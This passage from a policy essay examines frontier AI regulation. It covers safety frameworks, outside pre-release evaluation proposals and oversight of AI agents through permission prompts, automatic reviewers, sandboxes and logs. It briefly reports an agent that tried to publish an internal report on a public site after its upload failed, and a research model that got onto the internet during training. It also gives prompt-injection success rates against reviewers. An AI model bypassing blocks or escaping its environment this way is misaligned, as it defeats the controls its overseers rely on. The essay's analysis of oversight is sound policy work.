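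These scores predate the 2026 changes and rate the written frameworks rather than the companies' conduct. OpenAI's framework earned only a third of the marks, but its halt rule contributed to a pause. Anthropic scored highest, but removed its commitment to pause a few months later.

That removal is the best evidence for the main objection to safety frameworks, that companies can rewrite their own rules. A company will be most tempted to do so when a rule is about to work against its interests, which is when the rule is most needed. Companies rightly reply that they have to revise thresholds as they learn more about the dangers. OpenAI's 2025 revision, for instance, dropped persuasion from the dangers the company tracks but added AI self-improvement, which now looks like one of the most important.

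California's law limits the problem somewhat by requiring large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish any material change with their reasons within 30 days. But if a company counts a rise of 25 points in the novice test as High and its new model produces a rise of 27, it could raise the threshold to 30, publish an explanation about better test design, and probably still comply. Under the EU's Code, the company would also have to justify the change to the AI Office, which could dispute whether the new framework still meets Article 55.

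OpenAI has asked for stronger rules than these. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called on Congress to make national safety requirements mandatory.

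## Outside approval before a powerful model is released

A company that follows its own safety framework still decides for itself whether to release a model. In some industries, a regulator makes that decision. In the United States, for example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Scholars proposed something similar for AI well before the companies did, and by the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for outside scrutiny of frontier models. The plans differ most on whether anyone outside the company could block a release.

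### From an "FDA for algorithms" to frontier licences

In 2017 Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, proposed a new federal agency in *An FDA for Algorithms*. Certain complex and dangerous algorithms would need its approval before sale. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that there were satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. Tutt expected that the agency would not scrutinize the vast majority of algorithms. He sketched a scale from fixed sets of instructions to systems that can improve themselves, and wanted the agency to concentrate on the most opaque and dangerous types.

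Tutt also suggested what the agency might measure. It would need 95% statistical confidence that a self-driving car would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A tool that screens job applicants could not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20% among the applicants it favoured. For example, if a tool put forward 20% of the men who applied, it would have to put forward at least 16% of the women. The EU's AI Act sets no such figures.

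To show that it meets the car standard, even a car that never had a fatal accident would have to drive about 265 million miles. Over a shorter distance, a car with the highest fatal accident rate allowed would have more than a one in twenty chance of avoiding a fatal accident by luck. An agency could not measure the risk of rare disasters such as engineered pandemics by counting them, so it would have to judge a frontier model by its capabilities and safeguards.

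*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, applied the idea of outside approval to the most capable general-purpose models. They wanted governments to begin with safety standards and ways of getting information from developers, such as mandatory disclosure and audits. They considered licences justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the AI of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to its risks, but that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough.

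Regulators could require a licence to deploy a model widely or a licence to develop it. A deployment licence resembles drug approval, but it comes too late if somebody steals the model first, and it does not cover models that the developer uses only internally. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted it on several websites.

Companies also asked for licences. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. AIwire (2023) reported that some experts applauded the idea and others disdained it. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reports that Altman proposed an agency that could "take that license away" from a developer. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint also called for licences.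 R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* opposed them in the same period.

### How far the comparison with medicines goes

The strongest argument for prior approval is that it changes companies' incentives. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that rich technology firms can plan for regulatory fines as a yearly cost, whereas a drug company that fails to win approval has nothing to sell. The report also cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Developers who needed approval might put more effort into understanding why their models behave as they do.

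The same institute warned in *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* that approval could turn into box-ticking, draw attention away from existing enforcement powers and give companies a chance to capture the regulator. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours seriously considering approval for frontier AI, but says significant work must come first.

The comparison also has limits. A medicine has a fixed formula and a stated use, as do many of the more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices that, according to *Certified Safe*, the FDA had approved by 2024. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its developer may change it every few months. An agency would learn little by asking whether such a model is "safe and effective for its intended use", which is presumably why the 2026 proposals leave out effectiveness and test for a short list of dangers.

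### The interventions of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

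That month, however, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, Axios reported. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. The US government could therefore hold back a model even without a licensing law. This gave companies that had disliked the idea of a regulator a reason to prefer one with written rules.

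### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's framework, also published in June, is the most detailed of the company proposals. It covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is now advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough.

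A large developer would have to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. Anthropic wants the evaluator to receive the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would then publish a review that assesses the report's reasoning, judges whether the developer redacted too much, and states any disagreement about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish almost anything, including complaints about how the developer treated it.

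No model would need a permit in advance. A government agency would read the published documents and look for one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

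The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to limit these powers. They could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, with a provisional order available in an emergency. They could also forbid it to act "based on its own assessment of risk", so that it could act only on the four violations. The agency would have to treat comparable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court process.

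The second of these limits could stop the agency from using what it knows. Suppose government scientists have classified evidence that a model would help terrorists make a pathogen, but the developer and its evaluator both call the risk acceptable. The agency could object that the evaluator had too little access or skill, but not that its conclusion was wrong. The limit would prevent officials from using safety as a pretext to punish a company they dislike, which is a real danger. A court could also prevent that, without keeping the agency from acting on its evidence.

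By early November Anthropic had given members of Congress a bill that Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause losses above $1 billion, or leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, one of the four risks in June, is not a ground for blocking.

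Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only a federal judge in Washington could order one. NDTV's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers* adds that the draft prohibits every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The draft would also require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Going through a court was one option among several in June, but the draft makes it the only one, which would apparently rule out another overnight freeze.

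Anthropic has an obvious interest in that change, because the government froze its models. The change is also reasonable, since nobody had told Anthropic what standard its models had to meet. But it would slow the government's response, and a dangerous model can do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepare their arguments. The June framework's provisional order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it, deals with this problem better than requiring a judge's consent beforehand.

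### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's plan relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models under agreements with developers. The company's federal blueprint would make CAISI permanent, give it money, classified computers and freedom to hire quickly, and have its director report to a cabinet-level official. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

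Under the text, CAISI would evaluate models and recommend safeguards, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release a model, and would publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

An evaluation without a veto could still influence a company. Federal agencies would not be allowed to use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability, so a developer that ignored CAISI's advice and then caused a disaster could be held liable, and the warning would be on the public record. This pressure works best on a company with government customers and a reputation to protect, and less well on one that is about to lose to a competitor.

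OpenAI also wants yearly outside audits of whether large developers follow safety rules, and regular technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. The assessments would cover internal use of powerful models and progress towards AI that improves itself. They would therefore include systems that a check before public release would miss, such as the research model that got onto the internet during training in September.

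OpenAI's plan is for Congress to adopt what the company sees as an emerging consensus in California, New York and Illinois law, and then to override state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI's position on government power has changed since 2023, when Altman suggested an agency that could revoke licences. It may be changing again, as Lehane called in September 2026 for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, though he did not say who would enforce them.

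### Hassabis's standards body and Altman's forum

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that industry would provide most of the funding, because testing needs expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Axios reported that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board.

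The body would define a frontier model by its scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This avoids having to choose a compute threshold, although a developer might deliberately lower a model's scores to avoid meeting the definition. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Once its methods had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the United States.

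That last step would go further than anything in the Anthropic or OpenAI plans, since every frontier model would need to pass, even if no one had found a violation. The essay does not say how reliable the tests must be before they become compulsory, or who would decide. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. Without a date or a criterion for the change, the voluntary stage could last as long as the companies found it convenient.

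Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind. Hassabis hoped the body could start work before the end of the year. In September the White House instead signed a voluntary accord with six companies that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

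In July 2026, Altman also proposed a US-led international forum to set standards and analyse risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had earlier suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

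The forum's influence would therefore come from control over access to American technology, and would weaken as other countries' models improve. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect that allies would hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start.

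### The EU and the bills in Congress

The EU has no general approval procedure for general-purpose models. A provider whose model poses systemic risk has duties under Article 55 but does not need permission to release it. The AI Office receives the model report when the model goes on the market, so customers may already be using the model while officials are still reading about its safeguards. The Commission can act after release, for example by requiring the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The lack of prior approval is odd given that EU product rules require an outside body to certify an AI-controlled insulin pump before it is sold.

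One advantage of the EU's choice is that providers do not have to wait in a queue for approval. Another is that their duties continue after release, when users find uses that no tester thought of. The approach works badly for models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because no authority can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Some members of Congress want to go much further than the EU or the companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to a licensing system. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*,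 companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models, and a new federal department would have to approve each one before deployment. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently.

| Proposal or law | Who examines the model | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | An outside evaluator | An agency or a court, after one of four violations |
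| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody outside the company |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with government laboratories | Nobody at first, later the body |
| Altman's forum | International experts | The forum could withhold access to technology |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new federal department | The department, which must approve each model |
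| EU AI Act | The provider, which reports to the AI Office | Nobody beforehand, though the Commission can act later |

Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for independent audits before release. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

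### Who would control the watchdog

People use the term "regulatory capture" for two worries. One is that large companies will get rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for a protective "moat".

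The usual reply is that the rules would cover only a few companies. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and Anthropic's thresholds leave out developers with modest revenue and research budgets. This is a good answer for most startups. A new rival would face the full procedure once it caught up with the leaders, but by then it would be spending so much on training that it should be able to afford an evaluator's fee. The delay might be a bigger problem than the fee, because a 30-day wait hurts a company with one product more than it hurts Google.

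The other worry is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that fund it, and FINRA's record gives reason for concern. Kahn reports that in its first year with the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", FINRA labelled none. SLCG, an economics consultancy that advises firms in securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 deserved the label. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

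A majority of independent board members might not solve this, because FINRA's public governors already outnumber its industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues would instead bar AI companies from funding the writing of standards, although companies could pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a public interest mission, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil rights group, would do the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

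This division is more convincing than an independent board alone. But it leaves the government or charities to pay for the standards, so it loses some of the appeal that Hassabis's plan has for an administration that wants industry to pay. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws on finance to argue more generally that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight.

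### Too few qualified evaluators

Anthropic's framework would require developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months, although the company concedes that a mature group of such evaluators does not yet exist. Nguyen and colleagues call people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, and note that they increasingly work for private companies. The science of testing is also unsettled. Models get top scores on existing tests, results often lack an estimate of uncertainty, and a certificate may describe a version that the developer has since changed.

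CAISI's leadership changes show how hard staffing can be. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A rule against hiring anyone from the leading companies makes a regulator look independent, but it also excludes many of the people who know how to test these models. Waiting periods and bans on owning shares seem a better compromise.

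A shortage of evaluators matters more under some plans than others. Suppose six developers each release four covered models a year, and CAISI can examine only one model at a time, taking 30 days for each. It could evaluate about 12 of the 24 models in a year. Under OpenAI's rule, the other 12 could be released unevaluated once the deadline passed, so a company that disliked evaluations would benefit if Congress kept CAISI's budget small. If models had to pass an evaluation before release, as Hassabis describes, the other 12 would have to wait, and the companies would want CAISI to have more staff.

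OpenAI proposes building evaluation capacity before adding duties, which is sensible if someone sets a date for the duties to begin. Nguyen and colleagues would train evaluators through scholarships in return for public service and give them stable careers. They also suggest certifying a company's testing process and monitoring it continuously, instead of certifying each model once. This would save effort and cope better with model updates, but a sound process does not guarantee that each model is safe.

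A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies, and attackers could use its findings as instructions. Anthropic would require evaluators to match their security to the sensitivity of their access. Nguyen and colleagues want three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

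### Choosing a lenient evaluator

If developers pick their own evaluators, they can pick lenient ones. Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer could consult several privately and publish only the most favourable review. Suppose a model is dangerous and each evaluator has a one in five chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are independent, a developer that consulted five would have a 67% chance of finding at least one that missed it.

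Anthropic's June framework addresses "evaluator shopping". The government could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common fund could pay them. The Gujarat pollution experiment combined random assignment with pay from a central pool, and its results suggest that these measures work.

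The draft bill appears to have retreated from them by letting developers pay evaluators directly, provided the payment does not depend on the result. That condition stops a company from buying a particular verdict, but the company can still hire someone else next year, which gives evaluators who want more work a reason to be lenient. Companies issuing securities similarly paid for their credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If lawmakers keep direct payment, they could at least require developers to disclose every evaluator they approach, so that an unpublished review would arouse suspicion.

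### Open models

An approval requirement could be harder on developers who publish their models' weights. They often charge nothing for a model and may be unable to afford a long review. They also cannot control how people use a model once its weights are public, so they cannot meet a condition such as "monitor users for signs of weapons research". A rule that requires the safeguards OpenAI or Google can run on their own servers might amount to a ban on open models.

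Hassabis would put representatives of the open-source community on the board and judge open and closed models by the same benchmarks. Lehane argues that most open models do not compete at the frontier and that frontier safety rules should not become a de facto policy on open weights. Most open developers' models would therefore be exempt from those rules.

The argument for review before release is stronger for open frontier models than for closed ones, because a company can switch off a service but cannot recall published weights. Anthropic's remedy of restricting a model already in use would come too late for an open model. An agency should therefore examine an open frontier model before its developer publishes the weights, and accept that it may sometimes have to refuse a developer whose closed competitor would pass. Hassabis told Axios that open models could have dangerous cyber, biological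 and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

Approval rules are harder to enforce on foreign developers. Hassabis's rules would apply to any frontier model deployed in the United States, wherever it was built, but an American can download weights from a foreign website without the developer's involvement. Kahn adds that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military without seeking approval.

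### Endorsing audits in public and opposing them in private

Critics suspect companies of praising outside scrutiny in general while opposing particular bills that would require it, and they can find some evidence in OpenAI's record. Altman called for licensing in 2023, but the following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required yearly outside audits of large developers. The company said the federal government should set such rules, and the governor vetoed the bill. In September 2026 Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four other California bills, including one to designate qualified assessors of AI risk and another to regulate AI auditors. He acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of them before and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

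This is evidence of a changed position, not of secretly lobbying against a rule while praising it. Wanting one federal standard is also respectable. Tutt argued for one in 2017, before OpenAI had a product to sell, because a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation without making people safer. The preference becomes suspicious when a company uses it to replace state rules with a weaker federal one.

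Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the company's draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and reports of critical incidents. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in the company's framework. The draft has fewer grounds for blocking a model than the framework and appears to protect evaluators' independence less, so it is doubtful that it meets that condition. Congress could hold Anthropic to the condition by leaving state audit rules in force until federal evaluators have started work under rules at least as strict.

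## Supervising AI agents that act on their own

A model that passes every test before release still needs supervision once it is in use, and companies increasingly run models as agents. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. It acts through tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account, and each use of a tool is called a tool call. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejection emails.

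### Six seconds per action

Suppose the software firm replaces its hiring tool with an agent that handles 100 applications an hour. For each applicant it makes six tool calls: it opens the CV, checks the forklift licence in an official register, looks up earlier applications, saves a score, updates the applicant's status and sends a letter. That makes 600 calls an hour, so a recruiter checking every call would have six seconds for each. If she needed 30 seconds, she would spend five hours checking one hour of the agent's work.

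Slowing the agent to the recruiter's pace would remove most of the reason for using it. Reading faster would not help much either, because many mistakes can't be seen in a single call. If the register returns the record of another person with the same name, the agent saves a low score, changes the status and sends a rejection. Each step follows correctly from the one before, so she would find the error only by checking the whole chain.

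*Keeping an Eye on AI* lists what makes an intervention feasible, including how often people must intervene, how much effort it takes and how much harm a delay causes. Checking every call performs poorly on all of these, but reviewing only the daily totals may come too late to help the applicants.

### What people do with permission prompts

The simplest safeguard companies offer is a permission prompt, which requires the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the coding agent's users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

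A controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and the hiring agent would reach its fiftieth call in five minutes.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have taken less care than people at work. Anthropic also gains if customers accept fewer interruptions, and it reports that business customers who stopped using permission prompts completed about 25% more code changes. But a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in a mode that skips permission checks.

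These results cast doubt on the Spanish agency AESIA's advice to validate each action. If people catch one dangerous command in 20 after an hour of clicking, validation stops few such commands and mostly produces a record of approvals.

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to prompts about individual steps. When the agent presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, and the figure does not show that users reject the dangerous plans. But a plan requires one decision about something the user understands, while a prompt is often about a technical step she has no particular view on.

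Users also supervise agents by interrupting them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

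That may be partly true, but users interrupt for many reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often people stop something dangerous.

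Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather have regulators ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic's own experiment supports its case against mandatory approval, but the company has not published comparable evidence that people who monitor an agent catch dangerous actions in time.

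### Automatic reviewers, restricted environments and stopping points

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, a separate program that examines each proposed action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When given the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, it blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers had stopped six that it allowed, so having a person approve each action as well would have raised the total only to 943.

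The other 110 commands got past both. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval, but notes the remaining 11% and worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 such scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested with the reviewer on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer and 19.03% without it. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

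Claude models without the reviewer let through only 0.09% of the attacks on average, so most of the protection in this test came from the model. A buyer should not expect the same result from adding a reviewer to a weaker model.

A reviewer can also block safe actions, and Anthropic's article gives no rate for that. A wrong block probably does less harm here than in hiring, because the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. The alternative needs checking too. Inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public site, and the reviewer blocked it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

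Restricted environments limit what an agent can reach, regardless of what it or its reviewer decides. The firm could give the hiring agent an account that can read applications and write scores but cannot delete records or open the payroll. Nannini and colleagues want software outside the model to enforce such limits however the model behaves. The limits still work only if they are set up correctly, as OpenAI learned in September when a research model got onto the internet.

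A stopping point makes an agent wait for a person before it takes an irreversible action. This works well when such actions are rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls customers made through its programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, 600 calls an hour would include about five of these, leaving a supervisor about 12 minutes for each.

The hiring agent sends 100 letters an hour, which leaves its supervisor 36 seconds per letter, but she needs three minutes to read a CV. If she had to approve every letter, she would go back to clicking "approve" without reading the CVs properly. The two-day delay suggested earlier for the original tool works better because she can choose which files to read and cancel letters before they go out. For high-volume agents, making actions reversible is therefore more useful than adding prompts before irreversible ones.

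Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight by people, so an automatic reviewer cannot replace the recruiter, however well it performs. The firm could still use one to decide which actions she sees. Most agents do not face this requirement. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and the Act does not list writing code as a high-risk use.

### Whether Article 14 fits agents

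Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14 rests on assumptions that do not hold for agents. The abilities it lists depend on an overseer understanding the system's behaviour as it happens, and on someone being able to stop or reverse its actions. Designers of an automatic kill switch must foresee which events should trigger it, which is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after it has paid an invoice or sent an email.

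They add that the firm building the agent needs detailed knowledge of the underlying model to help users interpret outputs and detect failures. The Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough for that.

The argument about reversal is the strongest, because a stop button cannot take back a rejection that the applicant has already read. The argument about legibility is weaker, because Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not require anyone to read every action. A person can also use a stop button against a problem that no designer foresaw, provided she notices it.

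The European standard on human oversight doesn't seem to rest on this assumption either, since DIN's contents list includes a clause on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible.

Whether this answers Gardhouse and colleagues depends on what the clause requires in place of live intervention. A strict rule would make the provider build in limits or delays, or drop the function. A lenient one would let it carry on after recording that intervention is infeasible. The difference matters because intervention can be infeasible for different reasons. A car that brakes in an emergency cannot wait for its driver, but a hiring agent acts quickly only because the firm designed it that way, and it could send its letters a day later. A good standard would accept infeasibility as a reason to forgo live intervention for the car but not for the hiring agent.

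Nannini and colleagues identify a harder problem with agents that may adapt as they work. If the hiring agent scores CVs differently in June than in January and the firm cannot trace why, its earlier checks no longer apply to the system in use. The researchers conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

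Several scholars want to move most supervision to the periods before and after the agent works. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the person responsible first writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. The agent then plans and acts within this agenda. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for next time.

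The paper's example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her email, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, dozens of them an hour. She might tell it never to mention unpublished results and to pass on every message from a journalist. A human assistant would learn much of this from training and from working in the group, and she could ask him whether he understood why confidentiality mattered. An agent has no such background, and talking to it may not correct its behaviour, so she has to write down her commitments in a form that the agent can follow and she can check.

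The paper names four kinds of failure: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. She might forget to mention grant applications (specification). The software might turn the rule on unpublished results into a ban on attachments, which would let a revealing sentence through (translation). The agent might break a rule it received correctly (compliance), or she might skim the log and miss the breach (inspection). Separating these failures helps people decide who should fix each one.

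Under this account, she must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. That seems fair for somebody who chose the agent and wrote its rules. If the supermarket recruiter's managers did both, holding her responsible would be unfair, and they should answer for the agent instead.

The hiring agent normally rejects 85 of every 100 applicants, so a useful rule would make it stop and call the recruiter if it rejects more than 95 of 100 in an hour. This would catch a sudden fault, such as a register that stops responding. It would not catch a steady bias against older applicants that leaves the total at 85, so she would still need to read a sample of files. The paper accepts this kind of limit and presents rules set in advance as a complement to live intervention. It is a work of philosophy, and no experiment has yet shown that people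 who write such rules prevent more harm than people who answer prompts.

If several agents share a job, limits on each one may not cover what they do together. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight should shift to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents and passes work between them. In hiring, that is a sensible place to count rejections, because an agent that only scores CVs has no record of how many rejection letters another agent sends.

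### Agent identifiers and activity records

Outsiders also need to know which agent did what. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues assessed three ways to find out: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier attached to the hiring agent's requests could show staff at the licensing register that the requests came from an agent and which company runs it. If the agent then made thousands of mistaken requests, the staff would know whom to contact.

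A log of an agent's actions does not by itself show that anyone could have intervened. Janssen (2026) addresses this problem in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. An ordinary log might show that a letter went out at 10:40:06 and that the agent had permission to send it, but not who had the authority to hold the letter or how long that person had to do so. If the log also showed that the letter entered the recruiter's queue at 10:40:00, an inspector could see that the recruiter had six seconds to stop it.

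Janssen argues that a record needs to include both the legal meaning of each event and how the events relate, and that storing more of the same entries will not make up for missing information. This is convincing for yes-or-no facts such as the recruiter's six seconds, though even a complete record cannot prove that she was competent or paying attention. Janssen has designed an experiment in which panels of experts interpret different kinds of records, but has not reported results.

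### The Commission's position, and who counts as the provider

The AI Act does not mention agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are wide enough to cover them. An agent that deals with people must therefore meet the transparency rules, and a hiring agent must meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

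The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and is seeking outside help with evaluating agents' safety and security. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues found little in it about ways to control an agent, such as emergency stops.

Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, modules that work together count as one system. This rule also covers agents that coordinate through linked actions to serve a high-risk purpose, so a software firm cannot avoid the requirements for high-risk systems by having one agent score CVs and another send letters. A procedural function can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

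Firms usually build agents on another company's model, which divides the duties. Suppose the software firm builds its hiring agent on a model from OpenAI. According to Nannini and colleagues, the law then regulates the model and the agent separately. OpenAI, as provider of the model, has the duties for general-purpose models. The software firm, as provider of the agent, must design it so that people can oversee it, although much of its behaviour comes from a model the firm did not train. The supermarket chain is the deployer.

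As with the office chatbot, the chain could become a provider if it used a general office agent to rank applicants. Under Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, the original provider must then help the chain. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use.

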